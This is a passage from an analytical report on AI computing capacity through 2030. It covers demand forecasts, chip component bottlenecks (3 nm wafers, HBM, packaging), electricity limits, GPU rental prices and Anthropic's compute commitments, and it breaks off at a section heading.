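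Model size could change the answer by more. In May 2026 Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but it scored 152, eight points below GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was priced at $30 per million output tokens and Kimi K2.6 at $4. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI kept about half of its price as gross margin, while Kimi's developer sold close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 cost nearly four times as much to run. Serving everyone with a model like GPT-5.5 would cut capacity from 20 billion tokens a second to about 5 billion, only slightly above the upper estimate of demand.

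The leading models have since moved further ahead. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, according to Stewart. Customers who want the best available model can't substitute Kimi K2.6, however many tokens the world's chips could generate with it.

Efficiency gains, however, reduce the computing power needed for each task. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance with inference has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A task that needs a trillion-parameter model one year may need a much smaller one the next, which frees chips for other work. But cheaper inference also makes new uses worthwhile. These uses add to token counts, which don't show how much computing each token took. Some of the tenfold growth in tokens may have come from small models, such as those that write summaries for search results. If so, demand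 for computing power grew less than tenfold.

All the demand estimates also assume current prices. If demand exceeded supply, providers could raise prices or limit use, and some customers would switch to smaller models. Epoch AI expects that this would keep AI available to ordinary users, while the largest models would be used for work valuable enough to justify the cost, such as coding. The estimates therefore help indicate when capacity would come under pressure, but are of little use for predicting how many people would have to go without AI.

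### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, forecasts demand for training and inference by extending past trends. The compute used for the largest training runs had grown four to five times a year since 2010. The report projects similar growth to 2030, when the largest models would take about 1,000 times as much compute to train as those of 2025. It projects that total installed computing capacity will grow more slowly, at 2.3 times a year, and that each model will use about as much compute for inference over its lifetime as for training.

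Training runs can grow faster than the world's computing capacity for a while because each takes only a small part of it, about 2.5% when the report appeared. If capacity grows 2.3 times a year, it will be 64 times as large after five years. A training run 1,000 times as large as today's would then occupy about 40% of the world's chips, assuming it took as long. If capacity grows 3.3 times a year, the same run would need only about 6%. A modest error in the supply forecast can therefore make the difference between a run that is easy to accommodate and one that would crowd out other users.

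Deloitte forecasts that inference will rise from half of compute in 2025 to two thirds in 2026. If total compute grew 2.6-fold over that year, inference would grow about 3.5-fold and training 1.7-fold. ABI Research's longer forecast implies that the power used for inference in the market it covers will grow about 40% a year from 2026 to 2035. The computing capacity per watt of OpenAI's fleet rose about 35% a year from 2023 to 2025. If ABI Research's market improved at that rate, its inference capacity would nearly double each year, much slower than the growth in any of the recent token counts.

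Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to a yearly rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Another year of fourfold growth would take that rate to about $160 billion.

Anthropic's contracts don't yet cover that much. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), a commentary on the company's filing, puts its longer-term commitments at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027. It lists two agreements with SpaceX separately, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. If both continued for a full year, they would bring the total to around $83 billion, about twice the current rate. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements in 2027 with 90 days' notice, possibly before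 the replacement capacity arrives.

A further $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements depends on suppliers' financing, facilities or approvals, or can be terminated. Only $4.3 billion of that falls before October 2027. Press reports give much larger totals for compute deals, such as the $517 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI that Parekh (2026) compares in *AI*. These sums are spread over many years, so they are a poor guide to the companies' capacity in any one year. Labs also buy extra capacity at short notice, which won't appear in a list of commitments beforehand.

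| Forecast | Method | Growth it implies | Which use gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Extends past trends to 2030 | Largest training runs 4–5× a year, world capacity 2.3× | Roughly equal for each model |
| Deloitte | Adopts published predictions for 2026 | Inference about 3.5×, training 1.7×, if all compute grows 2.6× | Inference |
| ABI Research | Forecasts one market's power use to 2035 | Inference power 1.4× a year | Inference, which leads by 2033 |
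| Cape Fear Advisors | Adds up Anthropic's contracts to September 2027 | Spending about 2× in a year | Not stated |

Some analysts expect training to regain ground. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel that discusses a shift from inference back to training as AI systems become able to improve their successors, and more than $10 trillion of AI investment by the end of the decade. Dean's *AI 2027* forecast rested on similar reasoning. This argument assumes that a lab will be the most valuable customer for its own compute, whereas Deloitte's prediction assumes that people buy chips mainly to run models.

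### How earlier forecasts have done

Extending past trends has predicted investment fairly well. Stewart reported in June 2026 that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, in line with an earlier Epoch AI projection. Dean's forecast of the world's computing power at the end of 2025 was about 10% too low.

Growth in the size of training runs has been less steady. Since 2010, the computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3 times a year, according to Our World in Data. But in mid-2026 the largest known run was still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra, released 14 months after Grok 4, used not quite twice as much. Growth of four to five times a year would have produced a run five or six times as large as Grok 4's. Many of the newest models have no estimate, so the slowdown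 may be smaller than it looks. But the *AI in 2030* projection of a thousandfold increase already requires faster growth than the latest known runs have shown.

Forecasts of AI's commercial success have mostly been too low. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion by July. AI experts were more accurate than superforecasters and the public but still guessed too low, while company leaders guessed slightly too high.

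Todd's results give reason to doubt forecasts of slow growth in demand, such as ABI Research's. They are weaker evidence about how many chips AI will need, because revenue can rise when companies charge more or do more valuable work with the same hardware. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on inference compute roughly tripled between 2025 and the first half of 2026, so a forecast of its inference spending based on the 2025 ratio would have been about three times too high, even with a perfect prediction of its sales.

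Past underestimates also don't justify assuming that the labs' growth can continue indefinitely. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025. The five leading American labs together had about 38% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. If each lab's compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, the five would need every AI chip in the world by about the end of 2027. Before then, either chip production has to accelerate or the labs' growth has to slow. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a large acceleration in production would require dramatic changes in the economy.

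## What limits the number of chips that can be made and switched on?

An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, and a shortage of any one of them limits how many chips can be made. Packaging was the scarcest in late 2024 and HBM in 2025, and by 2026 the newest processor wafers were scarce too. Finished chips also need a building with enough electricity, which is hard to find in some places. But in 2026 the supply of chips seems to have limited the number of chips running worldwide more than the supply of power did.

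### From wafer to running server

TSMC makes processors on silicon discs called wafers, which it later cuts into separate dies. Its newest production processes have names such as 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm, with smaller numbers for more recent ones. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and joins it to its memory, the HBM, about 8 weeks before, so the HBM has to arrive by then. Epoch AI assumes that the buyer then takes about three months to install the chip. On these figures, a chip that starts work at the end of December began as a processor in early June or before.

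Those seven months apply only if the factory already exists. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that building a new one takes two to three years, as reported in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. For the next year or two, chipmakers can increase output mainly by getting more from existing factories or taking capacity from other products.

### How much of each component goes into AI chips

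Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's supply goes to the four largest American designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. The basic calculation for each component is:

- share = chips produced × amount needed per chip ÷ world supply

Companies rarely publish the number of chips they sell, so Epoch AI divides their revenue by estimated prices. For Nvidia and AMD it adds chips and parts that went into inventory. It then works out how much of each component the chips needed, allowing for faulty dies.

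Epoch AI estimates the world supply of each component differently. For wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue from 3 to 5 nm processes by the price of a wafer, then scales up the result to cover the whole market, of which TSMC has about 90%. For HBM, it uses estimates of the value of the HBM market from Micron, a memory maker. For packaging, it uses analysts' figures for TSMC's monthly capacity. It also shifts the dates to allow for production lags. Chips shipped in 2025, for example, used wafers from about September 2024 to August 2025.

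| Component | Time before shipment | World supply for 2025's chips | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers, 3–5 nm | about 16 weeks | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
| HBM | at least 8 weeks | $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | about 8 weeks | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |

Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI repeats the calculation with values drawn at random from plausible ranges and reports the median. The estimate for Google's and Amazon's use is probably slightly low because it leaves out their unfinished chips and stored parts.

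Hardly anyone buys HBM except for AI chips, so the four designers would take most of it even in a glut, and their high share doesn't prove that it is scarce. Better evidence of scarcity is that all three memory makers had effectively sold out by May 2026. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines to equip them, according to Epoch AI. The shares are more useful for judging how much capacity AI companies could still take from other buyers. In 2025 other products used nearly nine tenths of the advanced wafers, but less than a tenth of the HBM.

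### How the tightest point moved

TSMC could package 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, and the four designers were using nearly all of that capacity. By the end of 2025 TSMC could package 65,000 to 75,000. The designers' share of the larger total fell to 80–85%, and packaging stopped being the main limit.

HBM then became scarcer. Chinese companies had bought a lot of it in 2024, including an estimated 7 million stacks from Samsung in December. New American export controls closed off that market, but demand from the American designers grew by more than enough to replace it, because they were making more chips and each chip needed more memory. Nvidia's B300, for example, carries about twice as much as the H200.

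The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. It also found that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped grew 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year during the shortage. HBM still limited production because demand grew even faster.

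In 2026 the shortage spread to 3 nm wafers. This process had mainly been used for phone and personal computer chips, but most of the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's latest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3, moved to it at about the same time. The processors and networking chips in AI servers need 3 nm wafers too. In March 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. It also expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above their official capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some production steps to other factories.

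Chiam and colleagues thought that packaging was still tight but would keep easing. TSMC has little reason to build packaging lines for processors it can't make, and other companies can do some of the work. Nvidia, for example, hired Amkor to package H200s going to China, and Intel has a competing process. But in September the trade newspaper DIGITIMES reported that packaging was short again, along with 3 nm and 2 nm wafers (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). When suppliers match their expansion plans to each other's, several components can be short at once, and extra capacity for one then adds few chips before another runs short.

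### Why money can move wafers more easily than memory

AI companies can get more 3 nm wafers by outbidding phone makers. TSMC earns more from large, complicated AI chips than from phone processors, and AI has provided most of its recent growth, so it already gives AI customers priority. Higher memory prices also make phones more expensive, which reduces phone sales and frees more wafers for AI chips.

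Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the roughly 437,000 wafers that phone makers had planned to use on the 3 nm process in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more TPUv7s. At 2.3 H100e each, the TPUs would add about 3.5 million H100e, a sixth of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

However, each of those chips would also need HBM, and memory makers had none to spare. At 288 gigabytes each, 700,000 Rubins would need about 200 million gigabytes, or around 5% of 2026's HBM demand based on SemiAnalysis's figures.

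Memory makers can switch production lines from ordinary memory (DRAM) to HBM, but a given amount of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, and the newest generation, HBM4, may take nearly four times as much. Chiam and colleagues estimate that if consumers bought 25% fewer phones, computers and other devices, this would free ordinary DRAM equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, measured in bits. Converting that capacity to HBM at three or four to one would meet only 20% to 27% of the year's demand. A 10% fall in purchases, which is more likely, would meet about a tenth, and Chiam and colleagues think that memory makers have already planned for a fall of that size.

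Ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that memory makers now earn about as much from it as from HBM, or more. AI companies would have to pay above their current contract prices to persuade memory makers to switch production to HBM. Higher bids can increase the supply of HBM somewhat, but a large increase requires new plants.

Buying wafers from phone makers will also get harder. If AI uses 86% of 3 nm output in 2027, only the 14% used for other products could still be diverted to it. Making more AI chips would then depend on new factories or a move to 2 nm, as with HBM today.

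### What the suppliers reported in late 2026

At its results call on October 15, TSMC reported no sign of weaker demand and predicted that supply would be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to the iNews24 article *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026). TSMC plans to double its 2 nm capacity in 2027, according to *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%* (黃, 2026). It is also adding a 3 nm factory in Tainan, Taiwan, which should start mass production in the first half of 2028, and has brought forward the opening of its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027. In total, TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects, according to the transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*.

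By December TSMC was short of machines for its factories. At a ceremony in Arizona, its CEO, C.C. Wei, joked that TSMC had invited its equipment suppliers because "they did not give us enough tools", according to TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026). ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. A late delivery from ASML, or from another toolmaker such as Applied Materials or Lam Research, can leave a finished factory idle.

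SK Hynix said on October 28 that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. It described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, according to 권 and 박 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, but that includes purchases still under discussion. Its long-term contracts covered a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, so some of the remaining demand could still disappear. Some customers were considering HBM stacks with 8 layers of memory instead of 12, which would spread the supply over more chips but give each chip less memory.

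Micron expected RAM shortages to get worse through 2028 and couldn't say when supply would catch up with demand (Morales, 2026, *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*).

Nvidia says that supply limits its growth. In August it forecast that revenue would grow about 70% in its 2028 fiscal year, which ends in January 2028. It based this figure on the supply it could secure rather than the demand it expected (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%*). Nvidia raised the forecast to 75% in November (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). On December 1 its finance chief, Colette Kress, repeated the new figure and said that demand still exceeded supply (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return*).

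All these companies benefit when investors and customers believe that their products are scarce, so their spending is harder to dismiss as evidence of a shortage than their statements are. Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Taking on these commitments just to make its chips seem scarce would be expensive, since Nvidia could have to pay for parts it no longer needed if demand fell.

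### Do TSMC and the memory makers invest too little?

The technology newsletter Stratechery argued in January 2026 that TSMC had caused the shortage by investing too cautiously. TSMC's capital spending rose sharply in 2021 but then stayed roughly flat. It fell in both 2023 and 2024, even though OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the cloud companies were already spending far more. Factories take years to build, so those decisions still limited supply in 2026.

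Stratechery's explanation is that TSMC bears the cost of building too much, while its customers bear most of the cost of building too little. Let p be the chance that demand holds up, G the gain from a new factory if it does, and L the loss if it doesn't. The factory is worth building when:

- p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (G + L)

Suppose a new factory would earn TSMC $10 billion if demand held up and lose it $10 billion otherwise. TSMC should build it only if demand has at least a 50% chance of holding up. But if the extra chips would also earn TSMC's customers $30 billion when demand held up, the industry's total gain would be $40 billion, and the factory would be worth building for the industry as a whole at any chance above 20%. When the chance is between 20% and 50%, TSMC is right not to build the factory, but the industry misses out on an expected gain.

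TSMC has good reasons for caution. A factory costs nearly as much idle as busy, because most of the expense is the building and machines. In January Wei said he was "very nervous" about spending $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026 and warned that careless investment would be "a big disaster". He had spent months checking demand with TSMC's customers and with their own customers. TSMC also expected the money to add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027, so the investment depended on demand in 2028 and 2029.

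TSMC has since raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, about 50% more than it spent in 2025. In October it left that budget unchanged while raising its forecast for the year's sales growth to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Critics could see the unchanged budget as further evidence of caution, but the equipment shortage could also explain it, because TSMC can't install machines that its suppliers haven't delivered. The two explanations are connected, since TSMC's lower spending in 2023 and 2024 probably gave toolmakers less reason to expand.

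At first glance, memory makers seem able to invest more in capacity than they plan to. SK Hynix plans to invest at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in capacity in 2026, less than half of its third-quarter operating profit. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, although much of that comes from one-off gains on its stake in another memory company, according to Ganglani (2026), *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*.

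But SK Hynix's shares had also lost half their value since the middle of the year, partly because investors feared that spending on AI would slow. The company is building the outer structures of new factories early, but will open the clean rooms in stages and install machines as demand requires. If the machines are available when SK Hynix orders them, this shortens the wait for new capacity without committing the company to the full cost.

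Customers can encourage more investment by sharing the risk. In the example above, if they agreed to cover half of TSMC's loss in a slump, TSMC would build the factory as long as the chance of avoiding a slump was above a third. Nvidia's supply commitments work similarly, and SK Hynix's long-term contracts require deposits or other guarantees that customers will honour their orders. Stratechery doubted that requests alone would change TSMC's behaviour and thought that only competition from Samsung or Intel would. Chiam and colleagues reported that Samsung had some business from Tesla and Nvidia by March 2026. In October Wei said that TSMC didn't intend to leave opportunities to others, and confirmed talks about using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build. That fits Stratechery's prediction, although strong demand could have prompted the same response.

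### Chips or electricity?

More chip factories won't help if cloud companies lack the electricity to run the chips. Wei said in January that TSMC had asked a large cloud company about its power supply. The company replied that it had started planning five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". It had secured its power in good time, so its answer is weak evidence about companies that started later. By October TSMC had also sent its own team to check electricity supplies and data-centre construction in the United States. After allowing for both, it still expected demand to exceed what it could make.

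The International Energy Agency (IEA) gave more weight to electricity in November 2026. It found that delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of power equipment were holding back data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceeded what the local grids could support, and the IEA expected that developers wouldn't build all of them. It also listed shortages of memory and chip packaging among the limits on growth, which is compatible with TSMC's account.

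Local opposition makes some sites harder to use. On November 3, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

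Electricity can be the limit in these places while chips remain the limit for the world, because companies can send chips to places with spare power. Suppose chipmakers deliver 100,000 chips and each of two regions has powered space for 60,000. If developers want to put 90,000 chips in the first region, only 60,000 will fit, but they can send the other 30,000 to the second region and run every chip. More power in the first region would change where the chips go without adding to the total. If each region had powered space for only 40,000, however, 20,000 chips would sit idle until more power was available.

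Export rules restrict where companies can send chips. Large training runs are also harder than inference to spread over many sites, so a shortage of power at the best locations will tend to delay large training clusters more than services for users.

Electricity could also limit the world's total over a longer period. The IEA projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies. They used about 485 in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, adding an average of 44 gigawatts of demand. The AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 would have drawn around 18 gigawatts, so AI's power use would grow about 3.4-fold in five years.

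That is far less than AI would need if computing capacity grew 64-fold in five years, as the projection in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* implies. Even if computing per watt kept rising by 35% a year, as it did in OpenAI's fleet, AI would need about 14 times as much power. Computing per watt would have to rise by about 80% a year for 64 times the computing to fit within the IEA's power projection. The comparison is rough, and the IEA's figure is low partly because the agency expects chips to be scarce. But even if TSMC and the memory makers can supply the chips, computing capacity will grow more slowly than Epoch AI projected unless computing per watt rises much faster than it has at OpenAI or utilities add power faster than the IEA expects.

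## Is chip capacity short now, and could it turn into a surplus?

Chipmakers say demand exceeds what they can supply, but they profit when customers believe it. Rental prices and buyers' behaviour are better evidence. In early December 2026, large clusters of new chips with fast networks were still scarce, but smaller clusters were getting cheaper and more capacity was coming up for rent. A wider surplus could follow, because AI companies have promised to pay for far more computing than their customers have promised to buy.

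### How to recognise a shortage

When capacity is short, one more chip would earn its user more than it costs to supply, so buyers bid up rents. The rent on an older chip, such as the H100, is especially informative because it normally falls as more powerful chips come out. If it rises, buyers probably can't get enough of the newer chips. A shortage should also lead AI companies to limit how much their customers can use, drop projects for lack of chips, and pay extra for capacity that is available immediately.

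Usage limits and higher prices for short leases can occur even when chips are plentiful. A provider with idle chips may still limit its subscribers, because they pay a flat fee however much they use. If the limits apply only at busy hours, the chips may be idle at night. Short leases cost more than long ones because the owner bears the risk of not finding another customer when the lease ends. A change in a limit or premium is therefore better evidence of whether chips are scarce than the fact that it exists.

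### Rents since 2024

GPU rents fell for most of 2025. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, wrote that H100 rents dropped from $8 an hour to between $2.85 and $3.50 as more than 300 providers entered the market. An index from the data firm Silicon Data fell less, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025.

Within months the market had turned, and by April 2026 H100 rents had risen 40%, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, as demand for Claude and open-weight models rose sharply and newly funded labs sought chips. The investor Tunguz (2026) reported that rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips reached $4.08 an hour that spring, up 48% in two months. The gap in hourly rent between the B200, a Blackwell chip, and the older H200 was only $0.28 in November 2025 but later widened to $1.80, Tunguz found. Epoch AI put the general rise in rents at about 30% by May.

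The B200 kept getting dearer. Silicon Data's figures, in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, show that spot rents, for chips available immediately, rose 28% between May and November. Rents on 12-month contracts rose 22% and on 24-month contracts 14%. The smaller rise for longer contracts suggests that buyers expected the shortage to ease. If the two kinds of contract cost the same per hour in May, the figures imply a price for the second year alone:

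- rise for the second year ≈ 2 × 14% − 22% = 6%

Buyers in November were thus paying 22% more than in May for the coming year, but only about 6% more for the year after.

The newest chips had already started to get cheaper. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly decline on record for most contracts, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For most of the year there had hardly been a market in leases of less than three years, because AI labs and hyperscalers had taken almost every new chip on contracts of about five years. SemiAnalysis attributed the fall to new supply rather than weaker demand:

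- Nvidia and several smaller cloud companies are bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for leases of one to three years.
- SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on short leases.
- About 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting needs new tenants because of the American rule on remote access.

Buyers could now reserve as many as 20,000 GB300s for use from February 2027. If the first and third items draw 1,100 watts per H100e, as OpenAI's 2025 fleet did, together they would amount to about 0.8 million H100e, or 5% of the compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. The 300 megawatts adds nothing to the world's total, since the rule only moves those chips from one group of users to another. SpaceX's project is more than three times as large as the other two combined, so future short-term rents depend heavily on how much of that capacity SpaceX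 keeps for its own models.

| Chip | Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Rents, SemiAnalysis | To April 2026 | +40% |
| Blackwell | Hourly rents, Tunguz | Two months to spring 2026 | +48% |
| B200 | Spot rents, 钛媒体 | May to November 2026 | +28% |
| B200 | 24-month contracts, 钛媒体 | May to November 2026 | +14% |
| B300 and GB300 | Contract rents, 凤凰网 | November 2026 | −10% |

Changes in rental prices are more reliable than the price levels, which vary a lot between sources. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 transactions was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Another series, in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), put the B200 at $9.52 in late November, more than double Tunguz's spring figure for Blackwell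 chips. Silicon Data's index rose far less than that, so most of the difference must come from how the two sources measure rents. In both October and November, the H100 rented for more than the $2.36 of June 2025, which is a strong sign of scarcity for a chip two generations old.

### Two markets for chips

In response to SemiAnalysis, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that rents for large clusters with fast networks were still rising sharply, while clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips without such networks were getting cheaper. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) adds that blocks of at least 1,024 GPUs were hard to find even at a premium.

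SpaceX rents out large clusters, so Musk has an interest in high rents for them. The account is plausible, though, because large training runs need big clusters, while inference can often run on smaller ones. Cheaper small clusters should therefore do more for companies that serve models than for those that train the largest ones.

SpaceX was also looking for chips. Musk asked anyone with spare GB300s to get in touch, so that SpaceX could run its Grok model on them and use all the unrented chips in its Colossus 2 data centre for training. He wanted only chips that were already powered up, with good software support and security, which ruled out much of the new supply because it was due in 2027. A company can therefore urgently need chips for December while sellers are already competing to rent out chips that arrive in February.

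### Limits and dropped projects

AI companies have turned down work for lack of chips. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early 2026 that the company was making "very tough trades" and not pursuing some projects because it lacked compute, Tunguz reported. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents chips to OpenAI, raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. A supplier can impose such terms only when its customers have few alternatives. The longer contracts also protect CoreWeave if rental prices later fall.

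Anthropic initially offered one new model to only about forty organisations, but this is weak evidence of a chip shortage because security was part of the reason. Its coding agent, Claude Code, provides better evidence. The technology site devtake reports that Anthropic doubled Claude Code's usage limits because it was renting about 220,000 GPUs from Musk's company. If that is right, a shortage of computing capacity had been limiting how much people could use Claude Code.

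### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic's accounts show how expensive a shortage can be for a fast-growing company. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $5.6 billion on compute, its largest operating expense (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). The next quarter, compute spending rose from 48% to 58% of revenue (Makhana Mornings, *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus*, 2026).

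| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.06 | $1.71 |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic attributed the loss primarily to two items, according to its amended filing as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). One was $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The other was $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts and made up about half the quarter's compute bill.

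Anthropic didn't disclose the size of the premium, but the accounts give some idea of what it would have to be. If short-term compute cost a fraction r more than long-term compute, the extra cost was:

- extra cost = $5.0 billion × r ÷ (1 + r)

A premium of 13% would make the extra cost $567 million, as much as the whole operating loss. The premium would have to be about 50% to explain the entire rise in compute costs from 48% to 58% of revenue. Blackwell rents rose almost that much in two months in the spring, so such a premium is possible. But Anthropic may also have bought capacity for research or for customers it didn't yet have, and either would raise compute's share of revenue without any premium.

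Expensive short-term compute can still be worth buying. If $1.00 of it brings in $1.71 of revenue, the company comes out ahead as long as its other costs don't grow much. But $1.71 is an average over all the company's compute, including what it uses for research, and an additional dollar could bring in more or less.

Other figures in the accounts are harder to reconcile with a severe shortage. Price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A company that has to turn customers away would normally raise prices. But Anthropic may have been protecting its market share, or the new versions may have needed less computing per token.

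Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed the products, saying that users disliked several Claude models, OpenAI's Astra impressed people, and some customers objected to Fable's data retention terms. A lack of chips could also slow growth, but given these other explanations, the slowdown is poor evidence that Anthropic ran out of capacity.

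### How much has Anthropic promised to pay?

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to $895 billion. Much of the difference comes from what each total includes, although Anthropic also signed new contracts after its first filing on October 26.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* | Purchases of cloud computing |
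| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028–2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases and leases of chips |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | All compute commitments in the October filing |
| $895.4 billion | EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) | All purchases and leases, including those signed after September 30 or not yet started |

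The last figure, from the amendment of November 2, is the most recent and the most complete. Nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure. It leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without fixed dollar amounts. Forlini's total appears to include an earlier estimate for such contracts but leave out many of the leases, so subtracting it from $895.4 billion doesn't show how much Anthropic signed in between. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud did rise, from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion within a week.

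The total is also spread over nearly two decades, with about $447.5 billion due through 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027 is the most useful number for judging the immediate risk. It is slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the company couldn't pay it out of sales if sales stopped growing.

To keep $69.8 billion of compute at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue over the year. It would reach that if revenue grew by about 24% a quarter, half the third-quarter rate. Bringing compute back to 48% of revenue would require growth of about 33% a quarter. Both rates are very fast for a company with $17 billion of quarterly sales, but slower than any Anthropic reported in 2026. At the end of September, it also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available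 credit, enough to cover about two years of compute at that level.

Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Kahn reports that they had signed up for about $10.8 billion of future services as of June. Usage fees, which vary with the number of tokens, brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Some of Anthropic's own contracts are "take-or-pay", which means it must pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who accept multi-year minimums, which would reduce the mismatch.

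### SpaceX and the other landlords

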